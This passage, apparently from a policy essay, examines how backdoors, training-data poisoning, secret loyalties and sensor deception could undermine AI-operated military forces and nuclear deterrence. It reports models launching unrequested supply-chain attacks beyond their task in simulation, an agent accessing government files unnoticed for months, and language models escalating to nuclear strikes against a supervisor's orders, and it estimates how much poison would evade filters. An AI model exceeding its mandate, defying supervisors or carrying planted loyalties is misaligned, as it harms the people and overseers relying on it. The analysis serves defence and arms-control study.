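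In September The Next Web reported on a later test, in which the institute ran an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's safeguards against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs the model carried out a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder reaches a target by tampering with software the target gets from someone else. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the limits of the task. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in 6.3% of runs. The tests took place in simulation, but this is the kind of behaviour Sisson had in mind when she worried about a system exceeding its instructions.

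The nuclear scholar Thomas Fraise argued in 2026 that AI's growing skill at attacking networks weakens confidence in nuclear arsenals. The usual reply is that nuclear networks are isolated from the internet and do not resemble the simulated networks on which institutes test models. An AI system that is very good at finding software flaws still needs a way into the isolated network, and it cannot practise on a copy of a command system that nobody outside the government has seen. Skill with code also does not provide most of what Lindsay thought an attacker would need, such as long reconnaissance.

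This reply is persuasive about the chance of a break-in in the next few years, but less so about governments' confidence in their systems. A government can worry about an intrusion without seeing one, and Stuxnet's makers did cross an air gap. Isolation also protects AI-operated conventional forces much less than nuclear arsenals, because drones need radio links and many military AI models come from companies whose networks are connected to the internet. Fraise's argument concerns nuclear arsenals, so the point about conventional forces is an inference.

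Defenders can use the same models. Anthropic launched Mythos with Project Glasswing, a programme that offers the model for defensive cybersecurity work, and news reports in April said the National Security Agency had begun to use Mythos. The balance between attack and defence may differ between systems. A company can fix a flaw in its website within hours, while the owner of a missile's guidance computer may need months to test and install the same repair.

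### An agent that went unnoticed for two months

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI model that carries out tasks by operating software itself, opened files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of it only in August.

Nobody has shown that an adversary directed the agent, so the case is evidence about detection rather than enemy control. Detection was worse than in the nuclear false alarms. In 1980, officers at NORAD and the other command posts doubted their screens within minutes because the satellites and radars contradicted the displays. When an agent opens a file, there is no such contradiction, and both the portal and the agent keep working. Victims of ordinary espionage can take so long to find out for the same reason.

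A two-month delay would outlast many crises. An owner that needs weeks to learn what its own system did could go through a whole crisis with an undetected compromise, the situation Gartzke and Lindsay feared most. A military force might find out sooner, since it would have staff assigned to watch for odd behaviour, and one incident at one company cannot show what delay is typical. But a company that builds agents should be better able than most organisations to find out what its own agents have done.

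### The Pentagon's quarrel with its supplier

The second case involves open distrust. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024, and from March 2025 they had versions made for national security work, called Claude Gov. The terms for military work included bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic thought the model was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave.

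In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would label the company a supply-chain risk, and the formal decision followed on 3 March. The fullest public account is Judge Rita Lin's August ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

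In the government's risk assessment, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, argued that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He wrote that the department would then be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. In a court declaration on 17 March, he called it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter the model or shut it off before or during an operation.

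Anthropic replied that it had no means of doing this. After handing the model over to the department or a main contractor, it cannot see users' prompts, change the model or switch it off. A deployed model does not change by itself. To alter it, Anthropic would have to train a new one, and cloud companies and the department would test it before anyone used it. The government offered no evidence against this account.

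In his next declaration, a week later, Michael dropped the claim about interference during an operation and discussed only the risk in new versions. The government's later filings described the threat as "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might deliver a subverted update.

Anthropic's evidence addresses the first fear well but the second only in part. The department's tests compare a new model's responses with those of earlier models and of people, and laboratory experiments on backdoors suggest that such tests would probably miss a behaviour if the testers did not know its trigger. Lin found that the department had no reason to suspect Anthropic of sabotage, though she did not claim that testing would catch everything, and she noted that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected. The government itself conceded that Claude was no riskier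 than any other "black box" AI model, so its argument depended on whether it trusted the company.

### Two courts, two laws

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law behind the designation defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She read it as aimed at covert acts, not at a company that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the stated reasons looked like a pretext. In the days before the designation, Hegseth threatened to use a law that would have treated the company as essential to national security. The day after the formal decision, Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "we are very close here" on a contract.

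A second court reached the opposite result on 25 September. The department had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Anthropic challenged that designation in the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for a 2–1 majority, held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national-security tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions and said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, but it held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive.

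The majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. These restrictions differ from the contract terms, which Anthropic has no technical way to enforce on military systems. Training can teach a model to refuse certain requests, and the model keeps those refusals wherever it is deployed. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the appeal record described Claude refusing some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also ran into refusals in 2025, though it was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem.

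Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The judges therefore disagreed about whether a restriction the supplier announces belongs in the same category as one it hides. The two may have the same effect on a commander whose system refuses a task in battle, but they are very different for an inspector, because the department can test for a known refusal, plan around it or reject it before signing a contract.

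Thayer (2026) defended the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, arguing that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Seventeen former national security officials, including former national security adviser Jake Sullivan, opposed the department in an October brief to the appeals court. They warned that AI companies would stop building in safeguards if the Pentagon could designate a company over any safeguard it disliked, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

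The dispute was still open in late November 2026. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely. Lin's ruling still applies to the designation she reviewed. The appeals court's ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on defence work, but it does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Anthropic's products.

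### What the dispute says about doubt

Michael wrote only that Claude could contain a backdoor, and the government never claimed to have found one. The dispute is thus an example of what Futter called the fear of compromise, rather than compromise itself, and it is uncertain whether officials even had that fear. If Lin is right that the reasons were a pretext, the officials may not have believed their own warning, and the case is better evidence of a political quarrel than of how armed forces react to doubt. If the appeals court is right, the department had a real concern about a supplier it depended on. The published record supports Lin's suspicion better, because the department kept negotiating with the company it had just called a threat, and because the risk assessment came from the negotiator, although department rules assign that task to its intelligence office.

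Whatever the motive, the government's response shows how hard it is to withdraw a distrusted model quickly. Departments cut off access within days. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI. The order shows that Claude was being used in work the agency funded, but not that it had any part in nuclear command.

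The Pentagon could not move as fast. Hegseth's announcement required Anthropic to keep supplying the military for up to six months, and a later memorandum gave the department's offices 180 days to remove the products. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it noted that the country was in an active military conflict. The department thus allowed itself to keep using a model in wartime that it had described in its own risk assessment as a possible carrier of backdoors.

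## Doubt and deception: which nuclear findings hold for AI-operated forces

Four of the nuclear theorists' findings about doubt and deception might apply to AI-operated forces: a hidden compromise makes both sides overconfident, disclosure destroys the attacker's advantage, leaders who know their forces are vulnerable mostly hold back, and false alarms or bluffs can create doubt without any intrusion. Each depends on a premise about weapons, computers or people that may not be true of AI. The theorists did not test these premises against AI-operated forces or consider a case like the Pentagon's, in which a government keeps using a system it says it distrusts. Applying the findings to AI is therefore an inference, except where a named author makes the argument.

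### What an adversary could do to a model

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), the most detailed account of the threat, distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A sabotaged model might reason badly or waste computing power, and its owner would probably notice because its test scores would fall.

Subversion ranges from crude to sophisticated. A model with a general political bias, for example towards the Chinese Communist Party, shows it everywhere, so evaluators can find it by asking many political questions. A backdoor is harder to find. Banerjee and Aarne give the military example of a drone that fails to engage targets bearing a particular marker. The worst case is a secret loyalty, in which the model works out for itself how to serve the attacker and adapts to avoid detection. Banerjee and Aarne think current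 models lack the awareness and independence for this but may gain them soon.

In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted a simple backdoor in a commercial model by putting malicious text into public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train R1. Users could then get past the model's safety restrictions. One person did this without any access to the company, but getting a chatbot to break its rules is much less than disarming a drone force.

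An attacker who poisons public text cannot tell whether it will survive the developer's filters or have the intended effect, according to Banerjee and Aarne, who doubt that this method could produce a sophisticated loyalty. They add that an insider has far more control over the result but risks prosecution for espionage. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. A state that wanted to disarm one particular force would probably need an insider, so the attack that matters most for deterrence is among the hardest to carry out.

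### What a demonstration proves

In Gartzke and Lindsay's theory, a hidden compromise is dangerous because it invalidates an estimate that both sides had previously made correctly from the missiles on display. This finding applies fully to AI-operated forces only if rivals can display those forces in the same way.

An army could invite foreign officers to watch a drone swarm find and destroy fifty targets. The officers would learn that the swarm is capable, but not who would control it in a war. A swarm with a backdoor would perform just as well unless something triggered the backdoor during the demonstration.

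Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that an adversary has tampered with its force. A clean force passes 95% of exercises and a sabotaged one passes 60%. If the force passes ten exercises in a row, the chance that it is sabotaged falls to about 0.1%. But if the tampering is a backdoor, a sabotaged force would also pass 95% of exercises, and the estimate should stay at 10% no matter how many exercises the force passes. Leaders who have watched a thousand successes will probably become more confident anyway, while an attacker who knows the trigger will not change its estimate. Exercises could therefore widen the gap between the two sides' estimates that Gartzke and Lindsay feared.

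Arms control inspectors have had better tools for missiles than researchers now have for AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors had to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside, so experts built a detector that distinguished them by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Trained people on either side could check the measurement against an agreed standard. Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent for AI. Researchers are learning to trace how a model reaches its outputs, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

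Digital signatures solve part of the problem. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep signed records of every version of a model, so that an owner can check that the model in the drone is the one the laboratory approved. That would catch a swapped file, but not a model that was already compromised when the laboratory approved it.

Letting rivals inspect the model would create a risk that missile parades did not, because a rival with a copy of the parameters could search for inputs that fool the model. In this respect an AI-operated force is more like a conventional weapon than a nuclear missile, and its owner has a reason to keep secret the evidence that might reassure everyone.

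Russia's Status-6 shows how little a display can reveal about a weapon's software. In November 2015, Russian television cameras lingered on a briefing slide about Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone meant to carry a huge warhead to the American coast. Geist and Lohn (2018) write in the RAND paper *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* that most Western observers thought the leak was deliberate. The slide gave a range of up to 10,000 kilometres and a top speed. Because communication underwater is difficult, the drone would have to steer itself for much of the way, and no slide could show how well it would do that. Geist and Lohn also think Russia probably intended the drone as a last-resort second strike, and that Western observers mistook it for a doomsday weapon.

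There are also reasons to doubt that the first finding carries over to AI-operated forces. A missile test does not prove that the missile's command system is uncompromised either, so nuclear and AI-operated forces differ partly in degree. Rivals may also have no agreed estimate of the strength of AI forces, in which case a hidden compromise would have no shared estimate to upset. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that current measurements of its capabilities are imprecise. Governments will probably disagree about who is stronger even if nobody has hacked anything.

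Rendall and colleagues also argue that secret cyber attacks might lead one side into a confrontation without knowing that it had already been compromised, and that two sides might go to war with both expecting to win. This is close to Gartzke and Lindsay's most dangerous case. But Rendall and colleagues make the point briefly, as one step in an argument against racing to build AI far more capable than people, and offer no new evidence for it. They also mention ways very capable AI might help, such as monitoring arms control agreements and allowing states to make binding commitments.

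If everyone admits that AI forces are hard to measure, leaders have a reason to be careful, and a hidden compromise adds less to their existing uncertainty. The danger is greatest when leaders don't admit it. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists overconfidence among the effects new technologies may have on leaders in a crisis. The first finding therefore seems most likely to hold between two states that have tested their AI forces heavily and believe the results.

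### What the owner can do once it knows

The cyber commitment problem depends on how quickly the victim can repair the compromised system. If the owner of an AI force could not find or remove a backdoor even after learning of it, the attacker could reveal that it existed and still keep the advantage.

Banerjee and Aarne begin with an invented story of this kind, set in 2028. Chinese intelligence officers poison the training data of a popular American coding agent, which then writes subtle security holes into American software. The agent's developer discovers the problem nine months after releasing it. Because nobody can tell safe code from poisoned code, government and industry have to rebuild years of work, so the discovery itself does enormous damage.

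The story's premise has some experimental support. In the study *Phantom Transfer*, researchers told an AI judge exactly how their poisoning attack worked and what behaviour it produced, and the judge still failed to filter out the poisoned examples. In another, *Inductive Backdoors*, a model learned both a trigger and a harmful behaviour by generalising from examples that contained neither. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique for detecting either kind of attack in training data.

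Training a new model on filtered data would not necessarily help. One calculation uses a hypothetical model with five trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens. Poisoning it might take 250 documents, or about 287,000 tokens. If the developer's filter caught 99.9% of the poison, the attacker would have to plant a thousand times as much, about 287 million tokens, which is still 0.00029% of the training text. The calculation assumes that a result from models with up to 13 billion parameters holds for one nearly 400 times larger. It also assumes that the filter's misses are random. An attacker who knew how the filter worked could get more poison past it, but one whose documents resembled each other might get less through, because finding one would help the developer find the others.

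An attacker could therefore move from the "war" cell of Gartzke and Lindsay's table to the "coercion" cell by announcing a backdoor that survives disclosure. Both sides would then know that the target's force was unreliable, and the target might concede. On this reasoning, such a backdoor is less dangerous than one that disclosure would defeat, because its holder has less need for secrecy.

But the attacker would first have to prove its claim. It might make one drone turn back during an exercise, though the owner would then have a recording that included the trigger and could try to block it. An attacker that had planted several triggers could reveal one and keep the others secret.

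The two sides would also struggle to reach a settlement. Gartzke and Lindsay worried that a target might go back on a deal once it had repaired its systems. With a lasting backdoor, the target has to worry that the attacker will use it again after a deal. The attacker cannot prove that it has given up its access, because nobody can prove that the model has no backdoor. A government that expects further blackmail has less reason to concede the first time.

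The owner could also stop using the model. A government that grounds its drones removes the threat from the backdoor but loses the drones, at least until it can replace the model or find pilots. The attacker has then disarmed part of the force just by talking about the backdoor. In a crisis, the attacker might prefer this to using the backdoor, because it works without any fighting.

The old finding does hold for some kinds of compromise. What happens after disclosure depends on how the adversary got in:

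| Compromise | What the owner can do after learning of it | Place in the six-cell table |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has swapped the model's file | Compare it with a signed copy and restore the original | Detected and mitigated |
| Backdoor whose trigger the owner knows | Block the trigger, if the system can recognise it | Mitigated for that trigger |
| Backdoor whose trigger the owner does not know | Search, retrain, or stop using the model | Detected but not mitigated until a replacement is ready |
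| Secret loyalty | Replace the model, and check any model trained on its output | Detected but not mitigated, perhaps for longer |

This classification is an inference, but the first row relies on Banerjee and Aarne's advice to compare checksums. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file. The last row reflects their warning that a compromised model could pass its loyalty to its successors through the training data it writes for them.

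Disclosure also helps the defender. An owner who knows which behaviour to look for might be able to trace the training examples that caused it. Banerjee and Aarne call this an open problem, though an easier one than finding an unknown kind of poison. The attacker also loses its anonymity, and Banerjee and Aarne consider the risk of being identified one of the main restraints on states. But unless the owner has a replacement model of separate origin, neither advantage gives it a working force within days.

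### Restraint when the automation is in doubt

Schneider and colleagues concluded from their wargame that fear of cyber vulnerabilities creates no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. That finding depends partly on the vulnerable teams having other weapons they had no reason to doubt. The hack in the game affected only nuclear weapons, so teams could hold those back and still defend themselves with aircraft and ships, which most teams used after the invasion.

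A state that relied on AI for its conventional defence might not have this cushion. If it thought an enemy could switch off its drones and air defences, it might have to give way or resort to nuclear threats sooner. Doubt about an AI force could then make leaders less careful with nuclear weapons, even as it made them more careful with the AI force. The argument is weaker for a country that keeps plenty of crewed aircraft and ships, so how far the finding carries over depends on the country's other forces.

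Some of the vulnerable teams also saw automation as a solution, but it would be much less attractive to leaders who distrust the automation itself.

One could see this as good news, because a government that doubts its AI would have a reason to return decisions to people, which strengthens the "never" half of the always/never requirement. Suspected subversion also creates nearly the opposite of use-or-lose pressure. A subverted drone might attack its own side, whereas a broken missile does nothing, so an owner who suspects subversion has a reason to switch the drone off.

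There are also reasons for pessimism. Leaders who had spent billions on the AI system might play down the weakness, as many vulnerable teams did. A government may also distrust its AI but distrust its communications more. In a hypothetical case, leaders see a 30% chance that their orders will get through after an attack and an 80% chance that an automated launch system is free of tampering. If they consider only whether retaliation would happen, automation looks like the better choice. They might change their minds if they also considered what a compromised system could do in peacetime.

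Rendall and colleagues cite a similar worry from James Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb* (2023), that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Geist and Lohn argue that a large automatic retaliation is ideal for deterring a surprise attack in peacetime but likely to lead to disaster in a crisis, when both sides move forces around to send signals. A state that automates because it fears a surprise attack may therefore make its next crisis more dangerous.

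The players who showed restraint in the wargame were also human, and a leader's caution offers less protection if an AI system gives the advice or makes the decision. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments by Rivera and colleagues (2024), who had five language models play the leaders of invented countries in a simulation. The models chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but all five escalated conflicts to some degree, and most occasionally chose violence or nuclear weapons. Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in twelve later models, including nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's orders.

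Those simulations had no real stakes, and developers have since replaced the models with much more capable ones, so we cannot use the results to estimate how often a current military system would escalate. But the results do show that nobody should assume a model is as cautious as the wargame's players. Johnson, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, adds that AI trained on human data risks "baking the biases of states and designers" into weapon systems.

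Network design could also matter. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider argues that highly centralised command nodes can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. A single AI system that plans for a whole force looks like such a node, although that comparison is an inference. On the podcast *Horns of a Dilemma* (2026), she also raised concerns about surveillance networks becoming entangled with AI.

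Researchers could test the third finding most directly. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* calls on governments and funders to support experimental wargames on how AI affects people making nuclear decisions. It mentions a tabletop exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology on AI in nuclear command, but that exercise was not specifically an experiment. A closer test would give teams AI-operated forces and tell some of them that the enemy may have planted a backdoor. It would also vary whether teams had crewed forces to fall back on. Without such a test, the claim that doubt would restrain the owner of an AI force rests on how players behaved when they faced a different problem.

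### Claims that nobody can disprove

NTI's study group warned that a false but credible claim to have planted malicious code could do as much harm as the code itself. The danger depends on whether the target can disprove the claim in time, which would be harder if the claim were about an AI model.

Suppose that an enemy announces during a crisis that it has put a backdoor in a drone force, and the owner raises its estimate of the probability of a compromise from 10% to 50%. For simplicity, suppose also that clean models always pass inspection. If a scan that catches 88% of backdoors finds nothing, the estimate falls to about 11%, close to the original 10%. If an inspection that catches only 22% finds nothing, the estimate falls to about 44%. The owner would need nine such inspections, all independent, to get back to 10%. Repeating the same inspection nine times would not have the same effect,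 because it would probably miss the same backdoors each time.

More people could credibly claim to have compromised AI-operated forces than nuclear command. Lindsay thought that only other nuclear powers were likely to attempt a covert attack on nuclear command, so few would believe a small group that claimed one. But one person tampered with DeepSeek's model, and Banerjee and Aarne think that terrorist groups are moderately likely to attempt some kind of attack on AI systems, though less likely than states to succeed. A small group's claim to have poisoned a model trained on public text would therefore be harder to dismiss. Accidents could also look like attacks. If a drone ignores a target during a crisis, its owner may be unable to tell quickly whether someone planted a trigger or the drone failed to recognize the target.

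On the other hand, anybody can claim to have a backdoor, so the claim should not persuade many people, for the reason Gartzke and Lindsay gave about vague cyber threats. An attacker with a real but fragile backdoor would also want to keep it secret. If most people who announce backdoors don't have them, a sensible government should barely change its estimate of whether its forces are compromised after such an announcement.

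That reassurance weakens if real backdoors survive disclosure, because their owners would then have a reason to announce them too. Real threats and bluffs would sound alike, and each real threat would make the next bluff more believable. So if AI removes the cyber commitment problem, as it might for some backdoors, it also makes bluffing easier. This connection appears in neither the nuclear literature nor the writing on AI. It depends on attackers finding some way to prove a few of their claims.

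The best defence may be to never fully trust the model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend AI control, in which the owner assumes that a model may be compromised and limits what it can do. People or other software monitor its actions, and it works on narrow tasks in an isolated environment. A bluff would change little for an owner who already worked this way. However, a drone that needs outside approval before it fires is slower and depends on a communication link that the enemy can jam.

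Doubts about a force may alarm its owner's allies even if the owner stays calm. Geist and Lohn quote Denis Healey, a British defence minister during the Cold War, as saying that it took only 5% credibility of American retaliation to deter the Russians but 95% to reassure the Europeans. By that rule, a bluff that raised doubts about a force from 10% to 30% would leave enough certainty to deter an enemy but would still alarm the countries that the force protects. Those countries would probably also have less access to the model than its owner, so they would be less able to check the claim.

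### When doubt protects a deterrent

An adversary can also deceive an AI system from outside, by manipulating what its sensors detect. In this case doubt may help to keep the peace. A paper by Geist and Lohn reports on three RAND workshops in May and June 2017 with specialists in nuclear security and AI. It groups the participants' views into three camps. Complacents thought that AI would struggle with the tasks that could upset the nuclear balance. Alarmists thought that it might manage some of them but should have no part in nuclear war. Subversionists concentrated on an adversary's ability to trick the AI, and thought this could be stabilising or destabilising.

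The sharpest disagreement was over mobile missiles and submarines, which protect a country's ability to retaliate because they are hard to find. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could track and target them. A second group included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one AI model learns to make fakes that can fool another. This group thought nearly all machine learning is open to such manipulation, so a state could hide its launchers by deceiving the enemy's AI.

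The weakness that makes an AI-operated deterrent untrustworthy may also make an AI-assisted first strike untrustworthy. A state that doubts it can find every enemy missile has a reason not to attack. The same flaw in image recognition could restrain an attacker that relies on the model or disarm a defender that does.

The workshops were small, with 50 places across the three sessions, and they collected opinions instead of testing anything. AI has also changed a great deal since 2017. But Geist and Lohn's main caution does not depend on how advanced the technology is. They argue that a tracking system only has to look capable to be destabilising, and that one that nearly works may be more dangerous than one that does. Rendall and colleagues, again drawing on Johnson, likewise think unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

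The attacker therefore has to know that its AI can be fooled, and the defender cannot easily reveal this. A country that can reliably hide its launchers wants its enemy to know that a first strike would fail, but if it showed how it hides them, the enemy could retrain its model to find them. The cyber commitment problem thus also affects the defender, which has to keep secret the information that might prevent an attack.

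## Second-strike confidence: redundancy, shared models and the attacker's own uncertainty

Nuclear governments still trust their ability to retaliate, although they know hackers may reach parts of the system, because an attacker would have to defeat many different parts of it at once and could not be sure beforehand that the attack would work. An AI-operated force may have just as many weapons, but they may differ less than they appear to.

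### Why nuclear states still expect to hit back

The United States keeps nuclear weapons on land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, so no single method of attack works against all of them. Russia and China also move missiles on large trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, compared these arrangements on the podcast 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy said nuclear states invest heavily in backups that use different frequencies and different software. Some bunkers lie 700 metres underground, where they could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. He thinks an intruder might delay a response and so allow time for other attacks, but he expects enough backups to remain.

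Governments can also test much of the hardware. A test launch tells them something about every missile of the same design.

Some governments have prepared for the case in which every link to the leadership fails. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. If commanders conclude that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country, they open the letter, which may tell them to retaliate. An attacker who cuts off communications from London therefore cannot count on having prevented retaliation. The procedure leaves the crew with the hard task of deciding whether a loss of contact means that the country has been destroyed or that a transmitter has broken.

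The Soviet Union gave part of that judgement to machines. Schwartz and Horowitz describe how Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, worked once a person had switched it on. It used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one, it checked whether the communications link to the leadership was still active. If the link was down, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker. In most accounts, it would also fire rockets that broadcast the launch order, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026). Horowitz also notes that specialists disagree about how Perimeter functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

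Winter-Levy described Perimeter as a system that would retaliate automatically, which leaves out the official in the bunker. If the fuller account is right, sensors determined whether the conditions for a launch existed, but the official still had to order it. An attacker who faked the sensor readings and cut the communications link would also have had to deceive the official.

### What an AI-operated force keeps and loses

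The owner of an AI-operated force can keep some of these protections. It can buy drone aircraft, ships and ground vehicles from different makers, give them several kinds of radio link, and test their engines and weapons as it would any others. But if one model plans for all of them, a backdoor in that model affects the whole force, and exercises may not reveal it.

Crews are harder to replace. When a submarine is cut off from home, its crew can argue about what the silence means, and no hacker can rewrite the letter of last resort in its safe. A drone that loses contact must rely on its model alone. Its owner could store a similar fixed instruction in each drone, but the model would still have to judge whether the condition for following it had been met and then carry it out. An attacker who had compromised the model could interfere with either step.

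An AI version of Perimeter would have the same weakness. Schwartz and Horowitz mention that the American scholars Lowther and McGiffin argued in 2019 for a Dead Hand system for the United States. An article in War on the Rocks warns that hackers could use such automated launch systems to start a war between their enemies or weaken a country's ability to retaliate.

Nuclear forces can also suffer a common-mode failure, in which one fault disables many units because they share a component. The 2010 outage in Wyoming was an example, but it did not affect the submarines, the bombers or most of the land-based missiles. In an AI-operated force, the shared component could be the model in every unit.

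### Twelve units and one model

Suppose a force has twelve units, and an attacker's sabotage disables each with probability 0.95. If the failures are independent, the chance that all twelve fail is 0.95¹², or 54%. If all twelve run the same model and fail together, the chance is 95%. If the owner uses three different models on four units each, and the models fail independently of one another, the attacker has to succeed against all three, and the chance is 0.95³, or 86%.

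| How the force is built | All twelve fail | At least one survives | At least four survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve independent units | 54% | 46% | 0.2% |
| Three models, four units each | 86% | 14% | 14% |
| Two models, six units each | 90% | 9.75% | 9.75% |
| One model | 95% | 5% | 5% |

In the worked example of thermonuclear cyberwar, an attacker with 10 to gain and 100 to lose did not attack if it put the chance of retaliation at 10% or more. The force with one model falls well short of that threshold, and the force with two just misses it. Three models are enough to meet it, and twelve independent units far exceed it. The average number of surviving units is 0.6 in every row, so using different models saves no extra units on average, but it makes losing all of them at once less likely.

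These results assume that one surviving unit could retaliate in full. That is roughly true of a missile submarine, which can carry up to 200 warheads by Winter-Levy's account, but one surviving drone would hardly worry a large state. If serious harm takes four drones, twelve independent units become the worst design in the table, with only a 0.2% chance that enough of them survive. Three models then do best, because drones fail or survive in groups large enough to do that harm. The owner of a drone force should therefore aim for a few separate groups, each able to do serious harm alone.

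The 10% threshold also depends on the damage that nuclear retaliation would do. If the attacker would lose only 20 to a conventional counterattack, deterring it would require a 50% chance of retaliation, and even twelve independent units provide only 46%. A conventional force may therefore need more redundancy than a nuclear one to deter an attack.

The example also treats 0.95 as a figure the attacker knows, and assumes that different models fail for unrelated reasons. Both assumptions are doubtful.

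### How different are different models?

Engineers call heavy reliance on one kind of technology a monoculture, after the farming practice that lets a single disease destroy a whole crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan applied the idea to algorithms in 2021. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) summarises their result as showing that decision-makers who all adopt the same algorithm can end up worse off as a group, even if the algorithm is better for each of them individually.

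Using several models may help little if they have a common origin, though *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) observes that much research assumes a benefit. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes the "component sharing hypothesis", associated with Bommasani and colleagues, which holds that systems built on the same underlying model, or trained on the same data, tend to fail the same people.

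Models from rival companies also make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The errors of each pair had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in exact proportion. The study suggests that the errors are similar because the models learned from much of the same internet text, went through similar training to make them helpful, and have similar designs. Some answers had probably leaked into the training data, which makes the exact figures less reliable.

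Software offers a closer comparison, because engineers have long tried to gain reliability by having separate teams write the same program. Knight and Leveson ran an experiment to test whether such programs fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated it with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and found substantial common-mode failure. It also reports a study by Nogueira and colleagues, in which a majority vote among five models' programs gave less than half the gain in reliability that independent failures would have given. It cites another finding that, across many pairs of models, errors became more alike as the models became more capable, which is discouraging for armed forces that want the best models available.

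Models from different companies can make the same mistakes without sharing a backdoor. An insider who plants a secret loyalty in one company's model does not thereby compromise a competitor's. But an adversary who poisons public text that several companies train on might affect all their models at once. Weaknesses can also pass from one model to another through distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on a larger one's output. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* warns that the smaller models may silently inherit the larger one's defects.

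Suppose the three models in the twelve-unit force have a probability *s* of surviving or failing together, and otherwise fail independently. The chance that at least one group survives is then about 14% when *s* is zero and 5% when *s* is one, and it drops below the 10% threshold once *s* passes about 0.46. Three suppliers would therefore be enough if there were a one-in-four chance that all had the same flaw, but not if that chance were one in two.

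Counting suppliers does not reveal *s*. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that the number of companies or model families may overstate how diverse a system is, and that an auditor has to compare how the models behave. The measure in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* seems better suited to a defence ministry, because it counts the distinct attacks an adversary would need to compromise every model in a group. But testers can measure this only for attacks they know how to carry out, which excludes a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

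### The attacker's doubts

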